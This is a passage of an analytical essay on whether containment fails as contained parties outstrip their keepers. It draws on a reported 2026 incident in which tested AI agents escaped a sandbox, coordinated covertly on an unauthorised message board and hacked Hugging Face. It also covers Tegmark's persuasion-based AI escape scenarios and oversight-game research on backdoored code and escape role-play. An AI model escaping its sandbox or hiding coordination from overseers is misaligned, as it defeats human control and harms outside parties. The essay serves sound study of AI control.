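# Does containment get harder as the contained become more capable than their keepers?

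## The claim that containment gets harder, and the terms it needs

Containment means keeping someone or something within set limits when it might otherwise leave. Prisons contain people, and zoos contain animals. Intelligence services contain secrets, which in practice means containing the employees who know them. AI developers now contain AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. They run the agent in a *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions from reaching anything outside.

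People who doubt that humans could confine a far more capable AI often argue from older cases involving prisons and spies that escape becomes more likely as the gap in capability widens. Others find tired guards, empty posts and unread warnings in the same cases, all of which better keepers could have fixed.

Each setting has its own vocabulary, so a few common terms help. The *keeper* is the person, organisation or system whose job is to keep another party within set limits. The *contained party* is the one kept within those limits, whether a prisoner, an animal, an employee with secrets or an AI agent. The *capability gap* is how much more able the contained party is than its keeper at what matters for escape or containment, and it is negative when the keeper is more able. An *opening* is any flaw in barriers, procedures or people that makes escape possible.

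### The dispute after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes a hack that the agents coordinated over several days on an unauthorised message board.

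Ajeya Cotra, one of the two from METR, said in an interview for Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that focusing solely on securing the test environments is a "losing battle". She argued that a developer can harden its sandboxes, but its agents will be "much more capable in six months", and if they have the same motives as the July agents, they will try their hardest to find holes.

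The claim that containment gets harder compares two rates of improvement, so it needs a premise about each. Sandboxes can improve too, and the keeper can also use AI. Cotra and her colleagues used AI agents to get through more than 70,000 messages and files, and one of those agents had taken part in the hack. They did not believe it had deceived them, but could not confirm this. Containment is a losing battle only if agents get better at finding openings faster than developers, with whatever help they can trust, get better at closing them. Cotra's forecast concerns the agents' side of that comparison. She proposes a new science and minimum standards, so that models no longer have a motive to cheat on tests, and rules that apply to every company, which are remedies outside the comparison.

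Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, had made a similar point in early August. *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) reports that he expected smarter systems to have "more and more ability to escape control" and doubted that humans could contain them by "just outthinking them". He also repeated an old rule of security, that a defender must stop every attack because an attacker needs only one to succeed.

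Other commentators thought all this was too lenient on OpenAI. The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’* reported an exchange between Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, and Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University. Bengio expected more such attacks if AI development stays on its present path. Dignum saw the agents' behaviour as evidence about the developer's safeguards and test procedures. She called such incidents "a foreseeable consequence of underinvestment in containment and testing", and objected that talk of unavoidable side effects shifts the blame from a business decision to the technology. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI models escape Sandbox, hack Hugging Face during security test* cited Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge, who likewise said the incident suggested that the sandbox was not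 secure enough.

In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Marius Horatau (2026) made the technical case for this view. He wrote that OpenAI had isolated the agents from one another but left every agent able to reach a shared component with network access, which he called a classic failure of segregation. Makers of modern web browsers, by contrast, assume that their sandbox will eventually fail, so they add further layers of defence and monitoring to limit the damage.

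Horatau argues persuasively that the sandbox was badly designed. But by his own account, the agents had to find a previously unknown flaw in the shared service before they could use it. A weaker agent might have stayed inside the same sandbox.

### Kindergartners, mothers and managers

The claim predates the incidents. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Tegmark (2017) asks you to imagine that you are the only person older than five to survive a disease. Some kindergartners now hold you in a cell and want your help in making humanity flourish. The children veto any suggestion they think risks a breakout. They cannot read instructions, and they will not bring in tools they do not understand. Tegmark bets that you would try to get out even though you share their aim, because their supervision slows the work.

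Escaping from five-year-old jailers looks easy. You might break out of a cell they built, persuade one of them to let you out, or ask for a harmless-looking object whose use the guard does not foresee. For Tegmark, these routes have in common that the jailers "haven't anticipated or guarded against them".

The adult in the story is more intelligent than the children, but also stronger, more familiar with tools and perhaps held in a poorly built cell. If other adults had built the cell and the children held only the key, the adult would lose most physical ways out but could still try to persuade the children to unlock it. The story therefore makes the general claim vivid without showing how much intelligence contributes to the escape.

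Tegmark's longer tale in the same chapter is more useful here, because the keepers in it are competent adults. A company team, the Omegas, confines a superintelligent AI called Prometheus. Its escape is highly likely, he writes, because even he and the reader can see "several glaring security flaws". In one version, a worker alone on the night shift breaks a strict protocol after Prometheus shows him a simulation of his dead wife. The AI had never before asked for anything the rules forbade, and the team had begun to grow less wary. Tegmark writes that the Omegas could have required two people at the terminal, recorded every session and allowed only text communication. He argues that these precautions would not remove the danger, because a sufficiently persuasive machine might win over a whole group, and because the best escape routes are ones that humans cannot imagine and so will not block.

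Hinton's version is a single sentence whose wording has changed over the years. In May 2023, just after he left Google, he told CNN that he saw "very few examples" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, in a report carried by the television station KTVZ. Deseret News quoted nearly the same phrase from another interview that day. By August 2025 he was citing a mother and her baby as an example of such control, and Fortune (2025) quoted him calling it "the only model we have". In April 2026, Malay Mail's *‘Like a car with no steering wheel’* (2026) quotes him warning that there are "very few models" in which a far more intelligent party leaves a far less intelligent one free. This is a different claim, because only the 2023 sentence concerns whether a less intelligent party can contain a more intelligent one.

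The 2023 sentence is weak evidence. Successes may be rare because few have tried. Humans are the most intelligent animals on Earth, and hardly any party has ever tried to confine another far more intelligent than itself. Statisticians call the general problem *range restriction*, meaning that the observed cases cover too narrow a span of the variable of interest to show much about the rest.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, offered a counterexample from working life. "Most people have no problem leading groups of people who are smarter than themselves," he wrote in a post that Futurism quoted, citing politicians, executives and military leaders whose advisers are smarter than they are. Entrepreneur reported that he also described the future relationship between humans and AI as that of boss and staff. He expects this arrangement to last because, he says, AI assistants will have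 "hardwired drives to submit and not dominate".

This answers Hinton's sentence about control but hardly bears on containment, because a manager does not usually have to stop clever staff from leaving. They stay for the pay, out of loyalty, or because they like the work. Once a clever employee decides to smuggle secrets out, the case becomes one of espionage, and the organisation depends on its barriers and checks. The mother in Hinton's example is the same kind of exception as LeCun's staff, since she does not want to be rid of the baby.

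Both exceptions depend on the contained party's motives, and Cotra wants the effort to focus on motives too. LeCun thinks developers can build in the right motives. Tegmark's example of an adult who wants the children to flourish but still wants to leave the cell gives some reason to doubt that a shared goal would be enough. Prisons, zoos and spy cases show what happens once a contained party tries to leave, so they cannot settle that disagreement.

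### Two questions that people run together

Cotra, Hinton, Dignum, Neff and Horatau could all be right, because they were answering two different questions. Cotra and Hinton were considering whether future systems become more likely to escape as the capability gap widens and the keeper's effort stays the same. Dignum, Neff and Horatau were considering whether one past failure came mostly from the capability of the contained parties or mostly from their keepers.

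In an imaginary prison, every escape so far went through a door that an officer forgot to lock. The keepers are responsible for every failure, but if more capable prisoners notice unlocked doors more often, the odds of escape still rise with capability. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, combined the two positions after the July break-in. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, he saw "no guarantees that such incidents can be prevented" and also wanted the law to hold the companies liable for the harm.

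The second question needs a definition of fault. A *keeper failure* is an opening that the keeper's own rules or ordinary diligence would have closed. The standard is ordinary diligence because after almost any escape somebody can name a precaution that would have stopped it, so judging by hindsight would make almost every escape the keeper's fault. One common source of keeper failure is *complacency*, a decline in checking caused by a long period without trouble. The Omegas' fading wariness is an example.

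Even with that definition, the two shares need not add up to 100 per cent, because an escape can depend on both a keeper's failure and unusual skill. Prometheus would not have got out by that route if the night-shift worker had kept to the protocol, and the worker would probably have kept to it if Prometheus had been a clumsier persuader. If eight of ten escapes required a keeper failure and seven required unusual skill, then 80 per cent came from keepers, 70 per cent came from capability, and at least five escapes count towards both figures. An inquiry that looks only for broken rules will report only the 80 per cent.

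The answer also depends on what counts as an escape. British statistics separate escapes from two kinds of departure that take little or no skill. To *abscond* is to leave an open prison without overcoming a physical barrier. A *release in error* happens when officials mistakenly free a prisoner who did not deliberately contribute to the mistake. Counting these as escapes makes capability look unimportant.

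The first question has a different problem. Many keepers practise *matched security*, putting stronger barriers around those they think more able or more likely to escape. A skilled escaper behind a high wall may then get out less often than an ordinary prisoner behind a fence, and a simple comparison of the two would suggest that skill does not help prisoners escape.

AI researchers care about the answers because confinement is a standing proposal for handling dangerous systems. Yampolskiy's *The AI containment problem* calls keeping a superintelligent agent in sealed hardware a common theme of safety research. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, by Bloom and Multicore, calls the proposal "boxing" and reports that people in the field think it unlikely to hold in the long term, because it works only if the AI neither gets past the barriers nor talks a human into opening them. Boxing can at best delay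 escape if the odds of escape rise steeply with the gap in capability. But if the odds rise slowly and most failures are the keepers' own, then money, staff and enforceable rules could make boxing last much longer.

### What "more capable" is made of

Tegmark, Hinton and LeCun mostly compare the two sides by intelligence. But the capability gap has at least five components, and each side can be ahead on some of them.

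*General intelligence* is the ability to learn and reason across many kinds of problem. *Domain skill* is ability at a particular contest, here escaping or guarding. A brilliant mathematician may be bad at picking locks, while an officer of average intelligence who has worked the same wing for twenty years may quickly notice when something is wrong. Horatau stressed that OpenAI was testing a model trained to find and exploit software flaws, which is almost purely a domain skill. Chess uses the *Elo rating* to measure domain skill, and the difference between two players' ratings gives the expected chance that one beats the other. Nobody publishes such ratings for escapers and guards, so for most kinds of containment people have to estimate domain skill by judgement.

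*Knowledge of the barriers* means knowing how the locks, patrols, alarms and audits work, and where they fail. An insider of modest talent may know more about them than a genius who has just arrived. *Outside help* means anyone beyond the walls who helps, whether a friend with a car or a foreign intelligence service. In another of Tegmark's versions, Prometheus recruits an unwitting viewer of one of its films.

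The last component is *time*, meaning the hours the contained party can spend on the problem and the number of attempts it can make. Hinton's rule that an attacker needs to succeed only once applies here. He also noted the usual reply, that the defender may have more resources. Time does not always favour the contained party, because a keeper with plenty of staff can have them watch in shifts, while a lone prisoner must sleep.

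This breakdown further weakens LeCun's example. The advisers in it may be more intelligent overall than their leader and still know little about the organisation's security, which a specialist department handles, not the leader.

The settings that supply most of the evidence fall at different points along the gap, and any placement is rough.

- **Zoos.** The keeper is far ahead on general intelligence and on knowledge of the barriers, so the gap is strongly negative. The animal may be the better climber or jumper, and it has all day. Because no animal outthinks the people who designed its enclosure, zoo escapes give some idea of how often keepers fail without a clever opponent.
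- **Prisons.** Prisoners and officers are near parity on general intelligence, with wide differences between individuals. The prisoner may have years in which to watch the routine. The prison has the walls and the numbers.
- **Espionage.** Spy and spy-catcher are also near parity, but the spy works inside the security system and knows it, sometimes because running part of it is the spy's job. A foreign service may supply money and advice.
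- **AI agents.** The picture is mixed and changing. An agent may be ahead of its keepers at some tasks, the search for software flaws among them, and behind at others, and a comparison made in spring may be out of date by autumn.

Tegmark and Hinton had in mind a contained party with far more general intelligence than its keeper, and none of the first three settings has one. Extrapolating from a zoo or a prison to that case requires an assumption about how the odds of escape change as the contained party becomes more intelligent relative to its keeper.

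## Theory: how the odds of escape could depend on the gap

The simplest assumption about how the odds of escape change with capability treats a prison or a sandbox as a list of openings. Suppose there are N of them, and the contained party finds and uses each one with probability q, whatever happens at the others. It stays inside only if it misses all N, so the chance that it gets out is

P(escape) = 1 − (1 − q)^N

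Keepers mostly control N, which they lower by repairing walls and enforcing procedures. The contained party's capability affects q, which rises with skill, knowledge of the barriers, and time to look for gaps.

### Twenty openings or five

In a simple example, a careless keeper leaves 20 openings and a careful one leaves 5. Each keeper first faces a contained party with a 1 per cent chance of escaping through any given opening, then a more capable one with a 10 per cent chance.

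| | q = 0.01 | q = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 openings | 5% | 41% |
| 20 openings | 18% | 88% |

Closing openings reduces the risk in both columns, as Dignum and Horatau would expect, but by a smaller proportion against the more capable party. Closing 15 of the 20 openings removes 73 per cent of the risk when q is 0.01, and 53 per cent when q is 0.10.

In percentage points, the repairs reduce the chance of escape more for the more capable party (47 points, against 13 for the less capable one). The reduction is largest when q is about 0.09 and shrinks as q rises further. At q = 0.5, escape is practically certain with twenty openings and still 97 per cent likely with five, so the same 15 repairs lower the chance by only 3 points.

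But if a keeper closes every opening, N is zero and so is the chance of escape, however high q is. Closing the last few openings therefore matters much more as q rises. A keeper willing to accept a risk of about 5 per cent can leave five openings when q is 0.01, but not even one when q is 0.10.

None of this proves that capability makes escape likelier, since the model assumes as much by putting capability into q.

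The keeper may also not know of every opening. Suppose a building has 15 openings, q is 0.10, and the keeper closes the only 5 they know of. The risk falls from 79 to 65 per cent, and the keeper knows of nothing else to fix. Some openings hardly count as openings until someone is capable enough to find them, like the unknown software flaw that OpenAI's agents found in July. In such cases, greater capability raises N as well as q. Tegmark's remark that the best escape routes are ones humans cannot imagine amounts to claiming that, for a superintelligence, N never reaches zero.

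Openings can also lie one behind another, so that the contained party has to get through all of them. With three layers that fail independently, the chance of escape is q × q × q. If q at each layer rises from 0.01 to 0.10, the chance of escape rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. As q rises, layers keep the risk low for much longer than a single wall does, though the risk grows faster in proportion. If the same method gets through every layer, the chance of escape is still q, as it would be with a single wall.

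### Why nobody can divide the blame

We can also use the table to ask how much of a rise in the chance of escape comes from the prisoners' capability. Suppose a prison moves over ten years from the table's safest case to its most dangerous one. Budget cuts raise the number of openings from 5 to 20, and a more skilled population raises q from 0.01 to 0.10. The chance of escape increases by 83 percentage points, from 5 to 88 per cent.

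Changing both the prisoners and the building raises the risk of escape from 5 to 88 per cent, but the share of that 83-point rise due to capability depends on which you change first. If you change the prisoners first, the risk goes from 5 to 41 per cent, so capability accounts for 36 points, or 43 per cent of the rise. If you change the building first, the risk goes from 5 to 18 per cent, and changing the prisoners then raises it to 88, so capability accounts for 70 points, or 84 per cent of the rise. Both calculations are correct. They differ because each change raises the risk by more points once the other has happened.

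The cuts alone would have added 13 points and the prisoners alone 36. The other 34 points appear only when both changes happen together, and they can be attributed to either one, depending on which change is counted first. Averaging the two orders attributes 64 per cent of the total increase to capability, but dividing the shared points equally is a convention, not a finding about the prison.

Lewontin made the general argument about genes and environment in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006). If two men build a wall by laying bricks, you can measure what each contributed by counting his bricks. But if one man lays all the bricks while his partner only prepares the mortar, comparing the quantities of the two materials makes no sense as a measure of who did more. Lewontin concluded that when causes interact like this, it is "conceptually impossible"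 to say how much of a single event each one caused.

Statisticians often turn here from single cases to populations. They would ask how much of the variation in escapes across many prisons is associated with differences between prisoners, and how much with differences between prisons. The usual technique is analysis of variance, which divides the variation in an outcome among factors. Lewontin thought this replaces the original question with another one, because each factor's share depends on the sample.

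The table illustrates his point. The difference between a careful and a careless prison is 13 points if the prisoners are unskilled and 47 points if they are skilled, so any measurement of how much keepers matter depends partly on whom they were keeping. If every prison in a country has the same 20 openings, all the differences in escape rates will come from differences among the prisoners, however bad the walls are. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) reports wide agreement that dividing credit between causes makes no sense in a single case, and argues that analysis of variance is also badly suited to measuring their influence across a population.

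People can still ask what would have happened if one thing had been different. In the imaginary prison, repairing the building would reduce the risk from 88 to 41 per cent, and bringing back the old prisoners instead would reduce it to 18. These reductions of 47 and 70 points add up to more than the whole rise, so they can't be treated as shares of blame, but a governor with a limited budget needs to know them. Governors can usually change only the building, whereas an AI developer can also decide not to train the more capable agent.

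### What a narrow range hides

Lewontin's argument also applies to extrapolating from prisons to superintelligence. Suppose that the prisoners in some country all have a q between 0.010 and 0.012. In a prison with 20 openings, their chances of escape range from 18 to 21 per cent. Differences in ability therefore change the chance of escape by at most 3 percentage points, while going from 5 openings to 20 raises it by at least 13. A researcher with perfect records would conclude that maintenance matters and ability hardly does, and would be right about those prisoners. Yet somebody with a q of 0.10 would have an 88 per cent chance of escaping from the same prison.

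This is a numerical example of range restriction. Lewontin warned that an analysis confined to a restricted range of environments will usually "underestimate severely" how much the factors interact over the full range. He wanted a *norm of reaction* instead, a table that gives the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. For containment, that would be a complete version of the small table above, with columns running from zoo animals to superintelligence. Nobody has such a table, and there are no observations for the columns at the superintelligence end.

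One of the curves in his article shows why the middle of such a table can mislead. The curve is nearly flat across the conditions a species has commonly met in its history, and steep outside them. Prison designers aim for something like that flat stretch, because they build for the prisoners they expect. If they succeed, ordinary variation in prisoners' ability will have little effect on escapes, but this will be little help in predicting whether the prison could hold an inmate far outside the range it was designed for.

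A narrow range of data can also lead us to overestimate the odds of escape at larger gaps, because a curve that rises steeply between two observed points may level off soon afterwards. Matching security to prisoners' ability also distorts the observed part of the curve, because it puts the most able prisoners in the buildings with the fewest openings.

### Ratings for guards and escapers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure such a curve. Tegmark is one of the paper's four authors. They had language models play games in which one side, the guard, tries to catch or stop the other, which the paper calls Houdini and which is here the escaper. From the win rates they calculated two Elo ratings for every model, one for its skill as a guard and one for its skill as an escaper. If D is the escaper's rating minus the guard's, the standard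 formula is

P(guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

The base of 10 and the divisor of 400 are conventions from chess. The guard wins half the games when the gap D is zero, 24 per cent when it is 200 points, and 9 per cent when it is 400. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds against the guard by ten.

Guards usually start with an advantage, however. A prisoner trying to escape has to get past the walls as well as the officers. We can represent this advantage by adding a fixed number of points to the guard's rating.

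| Escaper's lead in skill | No head start | Head start of 200 | Head start of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 76% | 91% |
| 200 | 24% | 50% | 76% |
| 400 | 9% | 24% | 50% |

A head start, such as good walls, moves the keeper along the curve without changing its shape. It can therefore offset a large gap in skill, but a gap that keeps growing will eventually exceed any fixed head start. To keep the odds of escape steady, the keeper has to improve as fast as the contained party.

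All of this concerns domain skill, which need not rise in step with general intelligence. Engels and colleagues propose that this relation has three phases. Below some threshold, extra intelligence brings no benefit because the player cannot play the game at all. A toddler slightly brighter than average, for example, still never wins at chess. Above the threshold, skill rises linearly with intelligence. Beyond a second threshold, skill stops rising because the player has mastered the game, as in noughts and crosses, where two superintelligences would always draw.

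The guard's chance of winning depends heavily on the slope of the middle phase. Suppose guard and escaper start level, and the escaper then gains 400 points of general ability. If the slope is 1, the escaper's lead in the game is also 400 points, and the guard's chance falls to 9 per cent. If the slope is 0.5, the lead is only 200 points and the guard's chance is 24 per cent. If the slope is 2, the lead is 800 points and the guard's chance is 1 per cent. If the slope is zero, the guard still wins half the games, however capable the escaper becomes.

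Saturation matters even more when the gap is extreme. If the escaper's skill levels off after the first 200 points, general gaps of 400 and 4,000 both leave the guard with a 24 per cent chance. Much of the dispute about superintelligence therefore depends on whether escaping is more like noughts and crosses or more like a game that nobody has mastered. The answer may differ between barriers. Skill at escaping a sealed room with no way out saturates at once, but it is much harder to say where skill at persuading a human keeper would stop rising.

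Engels and colleagues first checked the three phases on a counting game with a known best strategy. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The researchers had models of different strength write programs to play the game, then let the programs compete. They measured general intelligence by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Ratings in the counting game were flat among the weakest models, then climbed, and levelled off once models had found the best strategy. The results fit this pattern less closely among the weakest models, which they suggest is because Arena votes partly reflect what people like to read.

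### Four games, four slopes

The researchers then turned to four games that resemble oversight. In the party game *Mafia*, villagers have to work out which player is secretly the villain. In *Debate*, a judge who cannot see the source text decides which of two debaters is right. In *Backdoor Code*, the escaper hides a flaw in a computer program and the guard has to say whether the program contains one. In the role-play game *Wargames*, one model plays an AI that wants to leave a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates the events and then decides whether the AI got out.

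The slopes differed a lot from game to game. The last column gives the paper's estimate for chains of guards, which are explained below.

| Game | More capable guards | More capable escapers | Success of the best chain at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | clearly better | better, but by a smaller slope | 13.5% |
| Debate | better | no better | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | slightly better | much better | 10.0% |
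| Wargames | better | hardly any better | 9.4% |

Only in Backdoor Code did the escaper gain more from general intelligence than the guard did. Even there, the guards started with a substantial advantage, and the strongest escapers won no more than about half their games against the weakest guards. The escaper's slope was steep because more capable models were more likely to produce a hidden flaw that worked at all. The working flaws they produced were no harder for a guard to spot. In terms of the three phases, many of the weaker models could not yet play the game.

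In Debate and Wargames, a more capable escaper did little or no better, but this is only weak evidence against Hinton's view. The lack of improvement in Debate is partly a product of the design, because the debaters on both sides count as the escaper, and a stronger model argues the true answer better as well as the false one. We therefore learn little about a strong deceiver with no equally strong opponent. The judge's rating did rise with the judge's own ability on three of the four sets of questions, and it stayed mostly flat on the fourth.

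Wargames has a different weakness. Its models only had to describe an escape, which is much easier than carrying one out, and a mid-sized model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated the game and decided what worked. Stronger models won no more often than weaker ones, which the paper suggests may be because models of all strengths tended to rely on similar strategies. Rule changes meant to make ability matter more had little effect. The narrator may partly explain why stronger models did no better, because a model cannot show more skill than the narrator can recognise.

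Still, the four games do separate the effect of a stronger escaper from that of a weaker guard, which the term "capability gap" combines. If the two start level, either change can open a gap of 400 points, but in Wargames only weakening the guard makes much difference to the odds of escape. Where the slopes look like that, a guard who improves keeps most of the benefit, however the escaper changes. Engels and colleagues conclude that developers should look for oversight methods in which the guard starts ahead and gains from intelligence, while the escaper gains little.

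### Chains of guards

The success rates in the table's last column are estimates for *nested scalable oversight*, a plan in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which people then trust to oversee a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so each rate is the product of the chances of success at each step, not the chance of success in a single contest between a guard and an escaper 400 points apart.

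Whether a chain of guards helps depends on the head start. Suppose the guard's job gives it a 400-point head start and both slopes are 1. A single guard then has an even chance of containing an escaper 400 points more able. Putting one intermediate model halfway between them leaves the guard at each step effectively 200 points ahead, with a 76 per cent chance of winning that step. The chance of winning both steps is 58 per cent. With no head start, adding the intermediate model lowers the chance of containment from 9 per cent to 6 per cent, because the guard at each step has only a 24 per cent chance of winning.

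For each game, Engels and colleagues tried chains of one to twenty steps and reported the best success rate for oversight. Debate had by far the highest, at 51.7 per cent, but a judge who flips a coin is right half the time. In all four games, the rates mostly fell as the escaper at the end of the chain grew stronger.

These percentages are also extrapolations. The strongest of the 14 models, a version of ChatGPT-4o, had an Arena rating of 1377, and the weakest, a small Llama model, had 1103. The largest gap the researchers could observe was therefore 274 points. To estimate the odds at a gap of 400, they understandably extended the straight lines beyond the data and assumed that no rating levels off. Range restriction is therefore a problem even in the one study that set out to measure the curve.

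The experiments mostly date from February to April 2025, and newer models have long since overtaken the ones tested. Later work has cited the results more than it has tested them. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), on deception between negotiating models of unequal strength, still uses the success rate of below 52 per cent at a 400-point gap as its reference. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) restates the finding that success declines as the overseen system grows stronger, then examines the narrower question of whether debate helps a weak judge give a stronger model more accurate rewards in training. Neither reran the four games on newer models. A rerun would be useful because some of the lines that were flat might slope once the models tested can work on their own for hours.

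The paper ends with the case where the contest repeats. If control can fail at regular intervals, with probability p on each occasion, the chance of keeping it through n occasions is (1 − p)^n. This is the formula used for openings, applied to occasions. If p is 1 per cent, the keeper has an even chance of lasting 69 occasions. If p is 10 per cent, the chance falls below even by the seventh. A keeper can therefore gain as much from holding the contest less often as from winning it more reliably.

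### Do smarter agents serve their employers worse?

So far in this section, capability has helped the contained party or made no difference. It might even help the keeper in a related problem that economists have studied for decades. A *principal*, such as the owner of a business, hires an *agent*, such as a manager, who knows more about the job and has interests of their own. The economist Robin Hanson used this research to argue against pessimism about AI in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. He was replying to Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had described a future in which humans gradually lose control to systems that pursue easily measured goals.

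When principals cannot see everything their agents know and do, the agents can keep some extra gains for themselves, which economists call agency rents. Hanson finds it plausible that the principal's losses from these rents grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If an agent's work becomes twice as valuable, the principal misses out on about twice as much but is still better off overall. Christiano's story, as Hanson read it, requires the losses to grow so much faster than the gains that the principal is ruined.

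Hanson writes that economists have found many things that make agents harder to manage, such as hidden actions, noisy results and easy coordination among agents, but have not found that smarter agents are more troublesome, other things being equal. Economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents, who are in effect infinitely smart, and typically imply that these agents earn modest rents. Hanson gives the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who has to hire people to run a kingdom. He says it is far from obvious that the child would do better with less intelligent ministers. He thinks the burden of argument is on anyone who believes AI is radically different.

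This is a persuasive argument about hiring, but it bears less directly on containment, because Hanson was weighing average gains against average losses. One commenter on the exchange observed that Christiano's worry is about the chance that at least one powerful system turns dangerous. A keeper has to plan for the worst case, and more capable ministers might make the worst reigns much worse even if they improved most reigns.

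Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, took the twelve-year-old literally and looked for real child monarchs. Richard III, the official protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed the boy and probably had him killed. In Ayutthaya, a kingdom in what is now Thailand, the chief administrator removed the ten-year-old king Athitayawong after 36 days. Armstrong also cited the Guangxu Emperor of China, whom the Empress Dowager Cixi placed under house arrest, though he was an adult by then.

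Armstrong also replied more broadly that Hanson had looked at economics and left out politics. Economists mostly study agents in places with working courts, where a manager who steals too blatantly goes to prison, but a regent with an army faces no such court. If Armstrong is right, Hanson's reassurance holds only as long as institutions or rivals can detect and punish an AI that abuses its position.

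### How often did child kings fall?

Another commenter pointed out to Armstrong that a few deposed children prove very little, because adult kings lost their thrones too. Only a comparison of the rates at which child and adult rulers were deposed would be evidence about the gap. If the rates were the same, that would suggest that a wider gap between ruler and minister does not make betrayal more likely. The commenter also cautioned that the ministers in all these cases were ordinary humans. The comparison varies the ability of the principal, so it provides no evidence about an agent far above the human range.

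Historians can supply part of the comparison. In *Minor Monarchs*, published in History Today, the historian Emily Joan Ward writes that nearly 100 rulers in Europe and Byzantium came to the throne before the age of 15 between 500 and 1500. She rejects the idea that a child's succession inevitably brought instability, but she describes frequent violence early in the period. After the Frankish king Chlodomer died in 524, for example, his brothers killed two of his young sons to keep them from claiming a share of power. By the eleventh century, royal children in many kingdoms were less likely to be murdered, and changes in inheritance left them with fewer adult relatives who had rival claims.

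The gap in capability between children and the adults around them was as wide in 1100 as in 524. If the danger fell anyway, customs and institutions probably reduced it. That supports Armstrong's point about institutions and is encouraging for anyone who hopes to manage a wide gap by improving the keeper's side.

Ward does not compare the share of child rulers who lost their thrones with the share of adult rulers who did. According to the University of Cambridge, the criminologist Manuel Eisner studied how 1,513 European monarchs died and found that many died violently. To answer the commenter, someone would have to split a count like Eisner's by age at accession and add the rulers who lost power but survived.

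Even equal rates would be hard to interpret. Kingdoms gave child rulers guardians and regents, as England did when William Marshal governed for the young Henry III. This is matched security again. The rulers who seemed least able to protect themselves got extra protection, which could hide a real effect of the gap. The protector was also sometimes the threat, as when Richard, Duke of Gloucester, took the throne from Edward V.

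Rules of succession seem to have mattered for adult rulers as well. Between 1000 and 1800, European states in which the eldest son inherited deposed fewer monarchs than states with other arrangements, even though being born first doesn't make someone better at handling ambitious ministers. *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* quotes Thomas Hobbes, who thought that without an "artificial eternity of life" for the state, people would return to war in every age. He meant a settled order of succession, which protects even a ruler who isn't clever.

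### What the economists' models leave out

After a long search of the economic research and conversations with several specialists in contract theory, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. The usual model makes both parties perfectly rational or limits both equally, so it can't show what happens as the gap between them grows. Hanson is right that economists have not found smarter agents to be more troublesome, but they had hardly studied the question.

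They found another assumption that matters more for containment. In the great majority of these models, the principal knows every action available to the agent. The agent may shirk or cheat, but never in a way the principal had not thought possible. In the openings model, this would mean that the keeper's list is always complete. Carlier and Davidson note that such models rule out by assumption the accidents that worry people like Tegmark. A few economists have modeled an unaware principal, but in their models the harm follows almost directly from what the author chose to leave off the principal's list.

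The branch of the research closest to containment, *optimal delegation*, is about which actions a principal should forbid when it cannot use wages as an incentive. Carlier and Davidson compare this to putting an AI in a box. But these models assume that the agent cannot take forbidden actions, and whether it can is the question in dispute.

Hanson replied that critics can complain about the assumptions of any theory, and that real employers are often unaware of what their staff can do. If models without such unawareness had failed to explain real cases, he argued, economists would have had every reason to write better ones. Carlier and Davidson agreed that the feared accident requires unawareness far beyond ordinary experience, and that this makes it less likely if the past is any guide. But they thought such unawareness would follow fairly naturally from a sudden and massive gap in intelligence.

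Hanson's argument about the burden of proof is reasonable up to a point, but the research he cites is weak evidence for either side because it contains almost no cases of a weak principal and a strong agent. Carlier and Davidson suggested looking instead at security, where guards have killed the national leaders and kings they were protecting. They thought these cases were closer to what people fear from AI than anything in the economics of employment.

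## Official inquiries: what they blame for escapes and undetected spies

Guards rarely kill the leaders they protect. Spies inside intelligence services are more common, and governments have studied the worst cases in detail. After such a case or a notorious prison escape, they send in investigators who can read the agency's or prison's files and question its staff, and sometimes the spy or escaper. Few other people get as close to the facts. The investigators usually put most of the blame on the keepers.

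In an intelligence service, the keepers are the security staff and the counterintelligence officers who look for foreign spies. Each document an undetected spy hands over is a small escape, so a breach comparable to a single prison break can go on for decades.

### Robert Hanssen at the FBI

Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and spied for Moscow, with long breaks, from November 1979 until his arrest in February 2001. For most of his career he worked on Soviet counterintelligence. He betrayed American strategies for nuclear war and dozens of human sources, at least three of whom were later executed.

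The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003) draws on more than 200 interviews, 368,000 pages of records and long sessions with Hanssen. The investigators concluded that he was not a "master spy". He deposited much of the KGB's cash in a savings account in his own name, at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. He used an FBI telephone line to communicate with his handlers and suggested that they recruit his best friend. In 1993 he approached a Russian military intelligence officer in a garage and introduced himself as an FBI agent who had spied before. The officer turned him away, and the Russians, who apparently suspected a trap, complained to the US government. The FBI investigated the approach but did not identify him.

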